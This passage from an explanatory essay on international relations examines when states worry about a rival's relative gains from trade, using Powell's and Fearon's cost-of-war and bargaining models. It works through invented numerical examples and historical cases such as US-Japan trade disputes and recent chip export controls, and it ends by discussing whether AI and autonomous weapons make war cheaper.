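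Their main result is that if the two countries are similar enough in size, both are better off trading, even though they may later fight. If one is much larger, it does better by refusing to trade, since it would gain very little and its rival would spend much of its own gain on arms. In the cases that Garfinkel and colleagues plot, the larger country prefers not to trade only if it holds at least 85% of the two countries' combined resources, more than five times as much as its rival. Refusal generally becomes more attractive as conflict becomes more likely, and less attractive if the two countries produce very different goods, because trade is then worth more.

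The economists chose the parameters behind these figures, so the figures are not estimates for real countries. But they support a weaker version of Morrow's claim that only a very unequal division could make a state refuse. The model produces such a division when the countries themselves are very unequal in size, and the most dangerous rivals are often closer in size than that. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, similarly expected relative gains from trade to be low among the countries that threaten each other most.

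The model is a limited test of Powell's argument because it fixes the probability of conflict, so neither country decides whether an attack would be worth its cost. The later model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos lets countries choose between war and a settlement. In agreement with Powell, they find that peace is stable above a certain level of destruction, however unequal the two countries are and even if trade between them is worth almost nothing.

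Garfinkel and colleagues also compare their 2022 model with three historical rivalries, but do not claim that any of them proves it. Britain and Germany had economies of similar size before the First World War. Trade between them nearly doubled between 1900 and the war, although Britain was preparing for a possible conflict from 1912. Materials from British colonies and loans from London banks supported the industry behind Germany's naval expansion, while British shipbuilders relied on German sheet metal.

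The United States dealt with Japan differently. Between 1937 and 1940, Japan imported 90% of the petroleum it used, and two-thirds of those imports came from the United States. American officials expected an embargo to do limited damage at home and great damage to Japan's war effort. Japan could also turn the oil into military power quickly, because it was already fighting in China. The United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half between 1939 and 1941 and moved towards a total embargo.

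After the Second World War, American officials thought they should have cut off trade with Japan sooner, and by 1949 they had designed export controls to hold back the Soviet bloc's military potential. America's allies began to drop their own restrictions in 1954, when they no longer feared that war was close.

Refusing to trade has dangers too. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, after the United States cut off its oil. Liberman argues that a state should consider how much more threatening economic conflict would make a rival. He also thinks unequal economic gains are less dangerous when there are several great powers, partly because alliances can shift.

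### Estimating conversion for a new good

Suppose A has to decide whether its firms may sell B a new alloy that makes jet engines lighter, and B can't get anything as good elsewhere. The figures for the alloy and for B's economy are invented.

The sale could help B's military in two ways, and each needs its own estimate. One is that B's airlines and engine makers would earn more, which the government could tax to buy weapons. The best guide to how much of this income would go to the military is how B has used earlier increases. If its national income rose by $200 billion over five years and its military budget rose by $6 billion, 3% of the increase went to the military. The growth of the military budget alone does not show this share. Garfinkel and colleagues cite figures published in 2019 that show a 212% rise in China's defence spending since 2005, but China's whole economy was also growing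 quickly.

B's peacetime behaviour may understate what it would do in a crisis, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with the highest share B has ever put into arms, including in wartime. If that share were 40%, B in the worked example would put 4 of its 10 into arms. A could deter an attack by spending 1.5 and would keep 2.5 of its gain. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because A keeps part of its gain at any share below 65%.

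B could also use the alloy in its fighter aircraft. The spending share would not indicate the military gain in this case, because a small quantity of the alloy might improve every aircraft B builds. The analyst would have to ask engineers how much better the aircraft would be, and military planners how much this would improve B's chances in a war.

A can estimate how long B would need stage by stage, as Grinberg does. Suppose B needs three months to place its orders, one to ship the alloy and thirty to redesign and build the engines, or thirty-four months in all. If A would need twenty-four months to improve its air defences to match, it has ten months to find out what B is doing. That might be enough if B has to test the new engines in the open. If engines for airliners and fighters look the same until the last few months, A should assume that it cannot respond in time, and judge the sale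 by what B's air force could do with the alloy before A catches up.

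## Judging how costly and how usable force is

Lighter engines would improve B's air force, but A has reason to worry only if B could gain by using that air force or threatening to use it. That depends on what B would lose in a war. The worked example set this loss at 5 or 20, but for a real rival, an analyst has to estimate each part of the loss separately.

### What belongs in the cost of war

*Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes, starts its account of the losses from war with the destruction of life and property and the expense of supplying and maintaining an army in battle. Other losses are easier to overlook. An attacker may lose trade, face sanctions from countries that took no part in the war, and have to garrison a hostile population for years after winning. A third state may take advantage while the attacker's army is busy. Retaliation also counts as a loss, even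 if it comes after the attacker has won every battle.

The list should include only losses that the war would add. The money B spent on tanks last year doesn't count, because staying at peace would not get it back. The wages of soldiers whom B would employ anyway don't count either, but extra fuel, ammunition and replacements do.

In the example, B's expected share of the stake in a war is 62, which already accounts for the 38% chance that B ends up with nothing. An analyst who also added "loss of territory" to the cost of war would count that loss twice.

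A's losses matter to B only if they damage what B hopes to take, but this can be enough to prevent a war. Suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of the stake, whoever won. B would then have a 62% chance of winning 80, which is worth 49.6, less than the 50 it already holds. So B would stay at peace even if its army suffered no losses.

The deal itself can add to the cost of war. In the example, B has already received its 10 when it decides whether to attack, so the deal does not restrain it. If some of the income were still to come, B would have to count it as a loss, provided that war would stop the payments. The evidence on wartime trade is conflicting, so it is not certain that war would stop them.

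Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, also measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, and notes that this cost is high for two states with little to gain from fighting each other, even if neither expects much damage. The cost can therefore change even when weapons do not. If geologists found a large oil field under A's border province, B would expect the same casualties as before, but they would be smaller relative to what B could win.

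### The whole bill for an attack

A cheap weapon does not necessarily make for a cheap war. Suppose that B could attack A in two ways, each with a 62% chance of victory. It could fire missiles that cost only 2, but A would then have a 50% chance of hitting back and doing damage worth 30. The expected cost is 2 + 15 = 17, which is above the threshold of 12, so B would not attack. Or it could send a force that costs 8 and leaves A only a 5% chance of doing the same damage. The expected cost is then 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, and B would attack. The more expensive weapon is the one that makes force usable. (AI, which a later section takes up, might lower the price of weapons without lowering the rest of the bill.)

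A defender can try to make an attack more costly by spending more on its own forces. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) estimate the effect of such spending using data from 161 countries over 75 years. A 12% increase in a country's military spending, about the average yearly change, was associated with a 1.8% rise in annual battle deaths in its conflicts and a 3.4% fall in its own casualties. The chance of a conflict ten years later fell by 2%. They conclude that even a sharp rise in the cost of war prevents few wars.

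If that is right, it need not count against Powell. In his argument, a rise in cost changes a state's decision only if it crosses the threshold. If most states are usually far from the threshold, the average effect will be small. But the average effect would also be small if leaders gave little thought to costs, so a small effect does not support him either.

The estimates are also hard to apply to rival states, because most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, they had only 61 conflicts and found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. But when they included indirect conflicts, such as one country backing the other's enemies, they found that an 11% increase in joint spending lowered the risk of conflict by 5.3% ten years later. Governments may also spend more because they expect a war, which would hide some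 of the deterrent effect. Finally, the figures don't clearly show a large effect on the cost of war and a small effect on its likelihood, because 1.8% more deaths and 2% fewer conflicts are changes of about the same size.

Another difficulty is that the people who decide on a war may not bear its costs. Fearon leaves aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, though he says in a footnote that he believes such mechanisms are very important in practice. In *Paradigm Shift*, a review of theories of war, Lake and Wan (2025) also note that key decision-makers often have different incentives from the state as a whole. If a war would cost B 20, but its rulers take full credit for any victory and bear only half the losses, they will act as though the cost were 10 and attack. An analyst should therefore consider how a war would affect B's rulers as well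 as B.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear war is the clearest case of a war that costs too much to fight. A state with *secure retaliation* can still strike back with nuclear weapons after a first strike, so its enemy can't avoid the damage by attacking first.

Suppose that A's retaliation would do 1,000 worth of damage to B, ten times everything at stake. If B would lose 5 in the rest of the war, another 7 in expected losses is enough to deter it from attacking, and a 0.7% chance of retaliation adds that much. B might reasonably doubt that A would fire its missiles once A's own cities were gone, since A would gain nothing by it. But attacking would be worthwhile only if B were more than 99% sure that A wouldn't retaliate.

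With retaliation this costly, most of what B could gain from a deal would not make all-out war attractive. Better engines might raise B's chance of winning battles, but they would not protect its cities. A discovery that let B track A's missile submarines would be much more dangerous, because B could then hope to destroy them before A could use them. (Whether AI could threaten secure retaliation in this way is a question for the section on attack and defence.)

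Theorists disagree about smaller wars. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in 1965 that when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a conventional one. Later writers called this the stability-instability paradox. On this view, B could seize a border province and rely on A not to destroy both countries over it.

Jervis and others replied that nobody can guarantee that a small war will stay small. Commanders misread orders, and a losing side may take risks. The economist Thomas Schelling had described how a state can deter an enemy with a "threat that leaves something to chance", a danger that events will get out of control even though neither government would choose nuclear war.

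The disagreement is largely about the probability of a nuclear exchange. Suppose the province is worth 5, B has an 80% chance of taking it, and the fighting would cost 1. B's expected gain is 3. If a nuclear exchange would cost B 1,000, a 0.3% risk of one cancels the gain. Snyder's argument holds only if the risk is below 0.3%, and the reply to him holds only if it is above. Nobody can measure a risk that small, because there have been too few wars between nuclear powers.

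The 1999 war between India and Pakistan gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether nuclear weapons make force unusable. A year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them, and hundreds of soldiers from each country died. Nuclear weapons had evidently not made all force unusable, but India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line, and the war stayed within a small stretch of mountains.

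A therefore has to apply the test separately to limited war, where both the stake and the cost are smaller. The alloy might considerably affect B's willingness to fight over an island even if it doesn't affect B's willingness to fight for A's capital.

The Cold War also gives some reason to doubt that secure retaliation ends the concern about relative gains. Both superpowers could retaliate securely by the early 1970s, yet the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls lasted until 1994. The controls make more sense if Western officials feared something besides all-out war, such as limited wars, technology that might weaken retaliation, or the expense of keeping up with a stronger Soviet military.

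### Threats short of war

Force can affect what a state gets even if nobody uses it, so someone who looks only at battles can miss its influence. The United States bought the Louisiana territory from France in 1803, and Fearon notes that military threats made in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell.

Both sides can usually do better by settling than by fighting. In Fearon's illustration, two players have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so neither will accept less. But any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. If one side is stronger, the range shifts in its favour. As Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement rather than how likely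 war is.

In the worked example, the deal shifts the range in B's favour. If A expects to concede just enough to make B indifferent between war and peace, its decision on the deal looks like this:

| Cost of war to each side | A concedes | A ends with | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 47 | Refuses |
| 7 | 5 | 49 | Refuses |
| 8 | 4 | 50 | Indifferent |
| 9 | 3 | 51 | Signs |
| 11 | 1 | 53 | Signs |
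| 12 or more | 0 | 54 | Signs |

When B could only attack or do nothing, A refused the deal at any cost of war below 12. Now it refuses only below 8, where the concession would be more than its gain of 4. A's concern about B's gain therefore weakens gradually as war becomes costlier. More generally, A signs if its gain from the deal is larger than the threshold (here 12) minus the cost of war.

A can hope to concede so little because B gains nothing by fighting for more once it has an offer worth as much as a war. But B might be able to commit itself to an ultimatum, for instance by publicly staking its leader's reputation on it. If war costs 9, A would get only 38 − 9 = 29 of the stake by fighting, so it would give up as much as 21 to avoid a war. B could then demand nearly all of that 21, and A would do better to refuse the original deal. With such an ultimatum, a costlier war makes A worse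 off until the cost reaches 12, because A has more to lose by resisting.

A concession can also make B stronger. Suppose each point A concedes adds half a percentage point to B's chance of winning, because the land includes a mountain pass or a port. At a cost of 9, A would then have to concede 6 instead of 3, and the deal would no longer be worth signing. If each point added a full percentage point or more, no concession would satisfy B, because each would give B grounds to demand more.

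A also needs something it can concede in the right amount. Fearon thinks states can divide almost anything in principle, by adding money or linking one issue to another. Princes often bought, sold and partitioned land, but he adds that nationalism has made territory harder for modern leaders to trade. If the smallest thing A could politically give up were a province worth 10, A would end with 44 at a cost of 9, so it would refuse the deal.

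Bargaining gives B a reason to lie about its cost of war, which makes that cost harder to discover. If a war would cost B 9, it can claim the cost is only 5 and try to get a concession of 7 instead of 3. Statements by B's leaders about their willingness to suffer are therefore poor evidence. A can learn more from things B could not easily fake, such as how much of its industry lies within range of A's missiles, or how its government behaved when earlier wars went badly.

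Even honest estimates can conflict. In Fearon's illustration, if each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. B's decision depends on how much it expects a war to cost, so A also has to consider whether B is likely to be too optimistic.

### When keeping the peace is expensive

The discussion so far has assumed that peace costs B nothing. In practice, each state has to pay for enough forces to make attacking it unattractive. Powell (1993) modeled this expense in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*. In each period, two states divide their resources between arms and the things they want for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. Powell identified conditions under which neither attacks, and showed that one of the peaceful equilibria gives both states more than any other does.

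A state that conquered its rival would no longer have to spend money deterring it. The worked example left out this reason for war. Suppose that A and B each have an income of 50 a year, must each spend 5 a year on arms to deter the other, and value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 10 today.

If B stays at peace, it has 45 a year, which is worth 450. If it attacks, it has an even chance of winning 100 a year and never needing to arm again. That chance is worth 500, minus the 5 B has spent on arms this year and the cost of the war. B therefore attacks if the war costs less than 45. The whole stake is worth 1,000 here, so 45 corresponds to 4.5 on the earlier scale. In the earlier example, any positive cost was enough to keep the peace between two equal states. Here a cost of 40 is not enough, although neither state has grown stronger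 or signed a deal.

Powell returned to this mechanism in his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*, which weighs what a state must spend on deterrence against what it would expect to lose by fighting to remove the threat for good. The mechanism can operate without the large, rapid shifts in power that he used to explain other wars.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who cared more about the future found it easier to cooperate. Here, a government that cares more about the future may be more tempted to attack, because it bears the cost of war once but saves on arms every year afterward. If B valued each year at only half of the one before, the later savings on arms would be worth 5 instead of 45, and a much less costly war would be enough to deter it.

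A rival's gain can therefore make the state that falls behind more dangerous. If a deal would strengthen B so much that A had to spend 7.5 a year on arms instead of 5, A might consider attacking before B grew stronger. While the odds were still even, A would attack if the cost of war were below 67.5.

Powell concluded that the problem of absolute and relative gains is superfluous. He presumably meant that once an analyst has worked out how many guns each state buys, asking whether states seek absolute or relative gains adds nothing.

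### How far a rival's arms limit cooperation

In Fearon's 2018 model, arms also affect how states settle disputes in peacetime. A state with a larger navy might get better terms over fishing grounds, for example, so it may buy ships without intending to conquer anyone. Both sides could save money by agreeing to build fewer. The *war constraint* is the limit on how far they can reduce their arms before one would do better to arm quickly and attack.

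A simplified version, with invented rules and numbers but Fearon's general logic, shows where the limit comes from. Two states each have territory worth 30 a year. They divide a disputed issue worth another 40 a year in proportion to their arms, so with equal arms each gets 20. Without restraint, each would spend 10 a year on arms, because spending more would cost it more than it gained. If both cut their spending to 5, they would still split the issue evenly and each would save 5 a year.

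Either state could cheat by arming a little more to get a larger share of the issue. The other can deter this by threatening to go back to spending 10. But that threat is useless against a state that plans to conquer its partner. Suppose B can secretly add 5 to its arms and attack before A can respond. B's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' total arms, and the winner takes everything and stops arming. As before, 1 a year is worth 10 today.

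| Arms that each state keeps | B's chance of winning after adding 5 | Cost of war needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 361 |
| 2 | 78% | 291 |
| 5 | 67% | 207 |
| 10 | 60% | 185 |
| 20 | 56% | 231 |

With arms of 5 each, for instance, B would attack with 10 against A's 5 and have a two-thirds chance of winning a stake worth 1,000. After B paid for its arms, attacking would be worth 657 minus the cost of war. Peace would be worth 450. War must therefore cost B at least 207 to deter it from attacking.

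If war costs 361, the two states can disarm almost completely. If it costs 207, they can cut their arms by half, and if it costs 185, they can't safely cut them at all. Below about 185, no level of arms keeps the peace.

The last row of the table shows why more arms don't always help. With arms at 20 each instead of 10, a surprise attack is less likely to succeed, but war has to be costlier to deter one, because B now spends so much on arms to keep the peace. Fearon describes this as a feedback loop, in which arming to deter an attack makes a state value the status quo less. In the better-known explanation of wasteful arms races, the *security dilemma*, a state arms to protect itself and its neighbour can't tell whether it is planning an attack. The waste in Fearon's model doesn't depend on such uncertainty.

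A more valuable territory or an advantage for attackers can also tighten the constraint. When war costs 250 in the simplified version, 3 units of arms each are enough to keep the peace. If the territory were worth twice as much, each state would need 9, because a conqueror would win more. If instead B's arms counted for 50 percent more when it attacked, each state would need 5 units rather than 2 to keep the peace when war costs 291. When war costs 250, no level of arms would keep the peace.

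*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), which extends Fearon's model, argues, however, that states' welfare follows a U shape as the advantage shifts from defenders to attackers. States do best when defenders have a large advantage, since they can then deter attacks with few arms. A shift toward attackers makes states worse off at first, but under certain conditions a further shift can make them better off, even though war is then likely.

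In Fearon's model, as in Powell's, the cost of war limits cooperation, but cooperation is measured by how much the states can disarm, whereas in the worked example A either signed a deal or refused it. B's gain can also hurt A in Fearon's model even when war is out of the question. Suppose that each state has 1 unit of arms, and that a deal allows B to afford 2. B's share of the disputed issue then rises from a half to two-thirds, and A loses 6.7 a year. A could reduce that loss by spending another 1 a year to match B, but it would still be worse off because of B's gain, even though neither state is going to attack.

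How far this revises Powell depends on the assumption in Fearon's model that stronger states get more of what is in dispute. If a war would ruin both sides, A could reasonably ask why it should give up fishing grounds to a rival that would never fight for them. A's position is weaker if B could fight a limited war or create a risk of a larger one.

In 2013, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way in crises between nuclear powers. But Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that same year that nuclear states did not succeed more often than other states when they used threats to make an opponent give something up. Conventional forces may give B more influence than a larger nuclear arsenal would, because B could use them to take the fishing grounds without starting the war that both sides fear.

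## Checking for other reasons to care about a rival's gain

Suppose A refuses to sell B the alloy for lighter jet engines. A may be afraid of B's air force, but it may also want to protect its own engine makers or hold out for a better price. An analyst who sees only the refusal can't tell which.

Powell's argument implies that a state will worry about a rival's larger gain when, and only when, the rival could profit from war. A state that objects to a rival's gain when neither side could profit from war must have some other reason. An analyst who attributes the objection to fear of attack will misjudge what would change the state's mind.

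### Grieco's objection and Powell's reply

Grieco's criticism concerned the second prediction. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), a three-way debate, he called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored important additional sources of sensitivity to relative gains. A state could fear attack as Powell describes and also mind a rival's gain for other reasons. Its concern would then persist even if war became unthinkable.

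Powell replied by discussing the value of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. In the alloy example, A might refuse because B's engine makers would take customers from A's own. An analyst could treat this as a preference and give A a higher k in Grieco's formula, or could leave A's preferences alone and add the competition between the two countries' firms to the model. Only the second approach implies that A would stop objecting if it had no engine makers to protect. Grieco can therefore be right that Powell's model is incomplete, but Powell's method is still the better way to complete it.

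The third participant, Duncan Snidal, had accepted in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. But he argued that it matters much less when there are more than two competitors, and thought it could not support the general realist case against cooperation.

The deal in the worked example, which gives A 4 and B 10, illustrates his point. Suppose A cares only about its position relative to its rivals. If B is its only rival, A falls 6 behind and refuses. If A has two other rivals that gain nothing, it falls 6 behind B but moves 4 ahead of each of the others. If all three worry A equally, its position improves on balance, so it signs. It should refuse only if B accounts for more than 40% of its concern about rivals.

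Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid confronting the realist arguments. Snidal answered with an additional proof that his central result did not depend on those assumptions. The result means that a state that signs a deal with a dangerous rival may still fear that rival but fear falling behind everyone else more.

### America and Japan in the late 1980s

The United States and Japan offer a good test of Powell's second prediction. Amelia Porges, a former lawyer at the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, writes that after 1945 America was Japan's protector and its major export market. There was no prospect of war between them. Yet by 1989, she writes, "revisionist" views, which favoured a harder line towards Japan, had become respectable in Washington.

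The political scientist Michael Mastanduno studied this change in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), which compares American responses to Japanese industrial policy in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, quote his finding of "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the American policy process. The government's response differed across the three industries.

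The fighter was the FSX, which Japan had agreed to develop from the F-16 with an American company. Critics in Congress objected in 1989 that the project would teach Japanese firms how to compete with American aircraft makers. Before the project went ahead, George H. W. Bush's administration reopened the agreement, obtained about 40% of the production work for American firms and restricted Japan's access to some of the software.

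These terms don't suggest fear of the Japanese air force. Washington had been urging Japan to do more for its own defence, and many critics of the FSX wanted Japan to buy finished F-16s instead. That would have given Japan modern American fighters sooner, but its engineers would have learned less.

For satellites, the government used "Super 301", a provision of the 1988 trade act that let it threaten sanctions against countries it accused of unfair trade. Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999) report that talks in June 1990 settled the dispute without sanctions. The terms were not legally binding, but Japan substantially kept to them. According to an American government guide to the *U.S.-Japan Satellite Procurement Agreement*, Japan promised open and non-discriminatory purchasing of satellites other than those for research and development.

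A government worried about what Japan's military might do with satellites would hardly have pressed Japan to buy better ones. It would also have had most reason to worry about the research satellites, which the agreement did not affect. But American satellite makers had an obvious interest in selling to Japan.

In high-definition television, the arguments were harder to separate. Rhonda Crane warned that choosing the wrong television system could harm both the economy and national security. She compared the electronics industries to a food chain, with advanced television linked to many others. By that reasoning, a country that lost the market for television sets might later lose the ability to make components for its weapons. American electronics firms asked for more than $1 billion in federal support, but the Bush administration refused.

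The government therefore did least about the product with the most remote military use. Powell's argument would predict this if Japan had been a military threat, but one would also expect it of an administration that disliked subsidising industry. Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Liberman complained in 1996 that earlier studies claiming to show relative-gains seeking had overstated their conclusions because they had not distinguished policies meant to protect security from policies meant to protect prosperity. The Japanese cases seem open to this criticism. Suppose that sharing an aircraft design would earn American firms $2 billion and Japanese firms $5 billion, but that the Japanese firms would later use what they learned to take airliner sales worth $3 billion to the Americans. The deal would leave the United States $1 billion worse off, so it would refuse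 even if it didn't care how much Japan gained. But someone who looked only at the aircraft contract would see the United States turning down $2 billion, apparently because Japan would get more.

Most of what American officials did about Japan fits that explanation. The case shows that a state can resist a partner's gains without fearing war, so Grieco was right that Powell's model leaves something out. It does not show that states still fear a partner militarily when war is out of the question, which would be a more serious problem for Powell.

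The dispute did involve some military fear, but it was about the Soviet Union. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviets machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter. Two years later, in *The Japan That Can Say No*, the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could change the military balance by selling its computer chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. An analyst who considers only the danger of war with the partner would miss this worry, so the test has to include anyone the partner might pass the gain to.

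Japan's own behaviour is also hard to explain by military fear. In the mid-1990s it was the largest supplier of aid to China and, apart from Hong Kong, China's largest trading partner. It was more sensitive to relative gains in its dealings with western Europe, which was no threat to it, and with the United States, its most important military ally, than with China.

### What changes when only the partner changes

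In real disputes, a government's partner, the product and the state of the economy all vary together. Survey experiments can change one and hold the rest constant, although they measure public opinion rather than officials' decisions.

The political scientist David Rousseau asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. He randomly assigned each respondent Russia, China, Japan or Canada as the partner. Yeung and Quek report that respondents were more likely to support an agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

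If people had been thinking mainly about war, Russia, with its huge nuclear arsenal, should have worried them more than Japan. Perhaps they saw Japan as a stronger commercial competitor, or did not mind a poorer country gaining more. In *Motivations for choice*, Rousseau concludes that how much people care about relative gains depends on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation, and that they often follow other principles, such as equity.

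An experiment by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro gives more support to a military explanation. They varied who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. As Yeung and Quek summarise the results, Americans were most in favour of restricting trade when the United States gained less than a wealthy enemy. Powell would expect hostility to matter. The partner's wealth could matter because a rich enemy can buy more weapons, but such an enemy is also likely to be a stronger competitor, so the result doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

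Yeung and Quek ran their own experiment during the trade war between the United States and China. When both countries gained, respondents wanted their own to gain more. But when the other country would lose, concern for its people offset that wish, even if the country was China. Someone who feared China's military power should have seen an economic loss there as an advantage. The respondents evidently cared about something else as well, perhaps because few people think about armies when asked about trade.

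In a national survey experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim, Americans as a whole supported a trade policy that created American jobs, whatever it did to jobs in the partner country. But those who saw trade as a contest over a fixed number of jobs, or who more strongly preferred that some groups dominate others, were less willing to support a policy that also benefited the partner. If people with such views came to power, concern about relative gains could grow even if the cost of war stayed the same.

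Trade between allies gives Powell more support. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found in 1993 that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them, which Yeung and Quek take as a sign that governments consider relative gains. An ally's larger gain can be useful, because the ally may spend part of it on the common defence. But allies often have similar politics and long-established commercial ties, which might encourage trade even without a military reason.

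### Liberman's forecast and the return of export controls

Liberman argued that security concerns about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He reasoned that with several great powers and shifting alliances, a state was unlikely to make itself safer by trading less with one of them. His evidence was Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and America's trade with Japan before the Second.

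Britain's trade with Germany is also hard to explain with Powell's model, but for a different reason than the dispute over Japanese industrial policy. The trade kept growing even though war between the two countries was a real possibility. One possible explanation is that their economies were similar in size, so they may have gained about equally. Snidal's argument suggests another, that Britain would have fallen behind France, Russia and the United States if it had given up German trade.

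The American case fits Powell's model more easily, because the United States reduced its trade with Japan as the danger to itself grew.

Liberman's forecast looks weaker after the export controls of the 2020s. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, citing their military uses. The forecast has held up better for economic cooperation in general. Total trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. Security fears interfered with trade in the products that seemed most useful to China's military, but they did not stop most commerce.

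His theory may also be sounder than his forecast, which depends on there being several great powers. China now matters far more in American policy than any other rival. In the earlier calculation, A refuses once B accounts for more than 40% of A's concern. If China's share of American concern is above the equivalent figure, refusing could make sense now even though it didn't in 1996.

Liberman's criticism also applies to the controls, because a government could cite security to hold back a commercial competitor. But American chip companies lost sales because of the controls and lobbied against them, which suggests that the policy wasn't meant to protect them.

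### Evidence that separates the motives

The reasons a government gives are weak evidence of its motives. In 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on Canadian steel, citing national security, although its defence secretary had said the military needed only about 3% of American steel production. Calling the tariff a security measure let the president impose it without a new law.

A government's response to changes is more informative. The table shows what A should do about the alloy under each of four possible motives, assuming it has only that one. The last motive is a simple dislike of falling behind, the kind Grieco's k represents.

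| What changes | A fears attack | A protects its firms | A wants better terms | A dislikes falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable checks keep the alloy out of B's military | Agrees | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| War becomes too costly for B | Agrees | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| A's own engine makers close down | Still refuses | Agrees | Still refuses | Still refuses |
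| B proves that it can't improve its offer | Still refuses | Still refuses | Agrees | Still refuses |
| B pays enough to end up gaining no more than A | Still refuses | Agrees if this covers lost sales | Agrees | Agrees |

In the last row, A still refuses out of fear because B's fighters would be better even if B gained no money from the deal. If B could use the product only to earn money, the payment would reduce B's ability to buy weapons and might remove A's fear too. Money is therefore most useful for separating the motives when the product itself has a military use.

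*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the third motive by comparing trade to the division of a dollar. The two sides divide even access to B's market, so A may hold out for a larger share without any thought of war. Unlike a state that fears attack, however, A would give up a profitable deal by refusing B's final offer.

Some observations do much more than others to separate the motives. Suppose an analyst thinks at first that military fear and protection of home firms are equally likely. A then bans a product that has military uses and that its own firms also make. If there were a 90% chance of such a ban under military fear and an 80% chance under protectionism, the ban would raise the probability of military fear only from 50% to 53%. If A instead banned a military product that no firm in A makes for itself, with chances of 60% and 10%, the probability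 would rise to 86%. (The percentages are invented, but the calculation is the standard way of updating a probability.)

A long list of banned goods also tells us more about A's motive than a single ban does. If A fears attack, the list should consist of the goods most useful to B's military, even where banning them hurts A's own exporters. If A is protecting its firms, the list should consist of the goods in which B competes with them. The list should also change with the danger. In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg expects a government to cut off more trade as a war comes closer to threatening the state's survival.

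However, not every sale shows that A is unafraid. A may be selling to protect its revenue, as Grinberg argues Britain and Russia did in the Crimean War. The clearest evidence of fear comes from goods that the rival can quickly convert to military use and that A can afford to stop selling.

Concern about a rival's gains should also fade when the danger of war does, as it did when America's allies relaxed their controls on Soviet trade in 1954. But American concern about Japan grew as Japan's economy boomed in the 1980s and faded as it stagnated in the 1990s, even though the chance of war between the two countries stayed close to zero.

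Trade restrictions can rise and fall with the danger of war even when fear of attack isn't the cause, because hostility affects commerce in other ways. Leaders who quarrel over territory may raise tariffs to punish each other and lower them when relations improve. An analyst should therefore compare products as well as years. If A lifts its restrictions on furniture and jet engines at the same time, the change probably reflects better relations. If A has been selling furniture all along and begins to sell engines only after B loses the means to attack, fear of attack is the more likely reason A withheld them.

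## Whether AI makes force cheaper to use

If B would lose 20 in a war today, A can agree to a deal that gives B the larger gain. But a new technology, most obviously artificial intelligence (AI), might later make war cheaper while B still has that gain. Armies already use AI to guide some drones, and *autonomous weapons*, which can find and attack targets without a human directing each strike, might one day replace many soldiers at the front.

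People who say that AI will make war cheaper can mean that weapons will cost less, that the side using them will lose fewer soldiers, or that the whole war will cost less. Only the cost of the whole war enters Powell's condition, and that cost can stay high even if weapons become much cheaper and safer to use.

### Where the savings fall

In the worked example, the deal raises B's chance of winning to 62%, and B attacks only if war would cost it less than 12. Suppose war would cost B 20, made up of 2 for equipment, 4 for dead and wounded soldiers, and 14 for the damage A would do to B's cities, industry and trade. Suppose AI then halves the cost of equipment and keeps most of B's soldiers away from the fighting, so that equipment and casualties cost 1 each. B's forces now cost 2 instead of 6, but the war still costs 16, so B does not attack and A can sign the deal. The same would be true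 if B's forces cost nothing, because the damage from A would still cost B 14.

A has to worry again only if the damage falls too. If AI also improved B's air defences enough to cut the damage to 9, the war would cost 11 and B would attack. (If A could satisfy B with a concession, it should refuse the deal only when the cost falls below 8, which would mean damage below 6.)

The result would be different if the 20 consisted of 14 for forces and 6 for damage. Cutting the cost of forces by the same two-thirds would then reduce the total to 10.7, so B would attack even though A could do as much damage as before. A therefore needs to know how much of B's total cost would come from B's own forces and how much from the damage A could do.

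In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) likewise separate the cost of using force from the cost of war. They argue that a state's cost of war comes largely from the harm its opponent does, and they don't expect an impenetrable defence soon. They therefore expect autonomous weapons to have a relatively small effect on crises between states that can badly damage each other, and a much larger effect when a strong state confronts a weak one.

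### What else AI changes in the bargain

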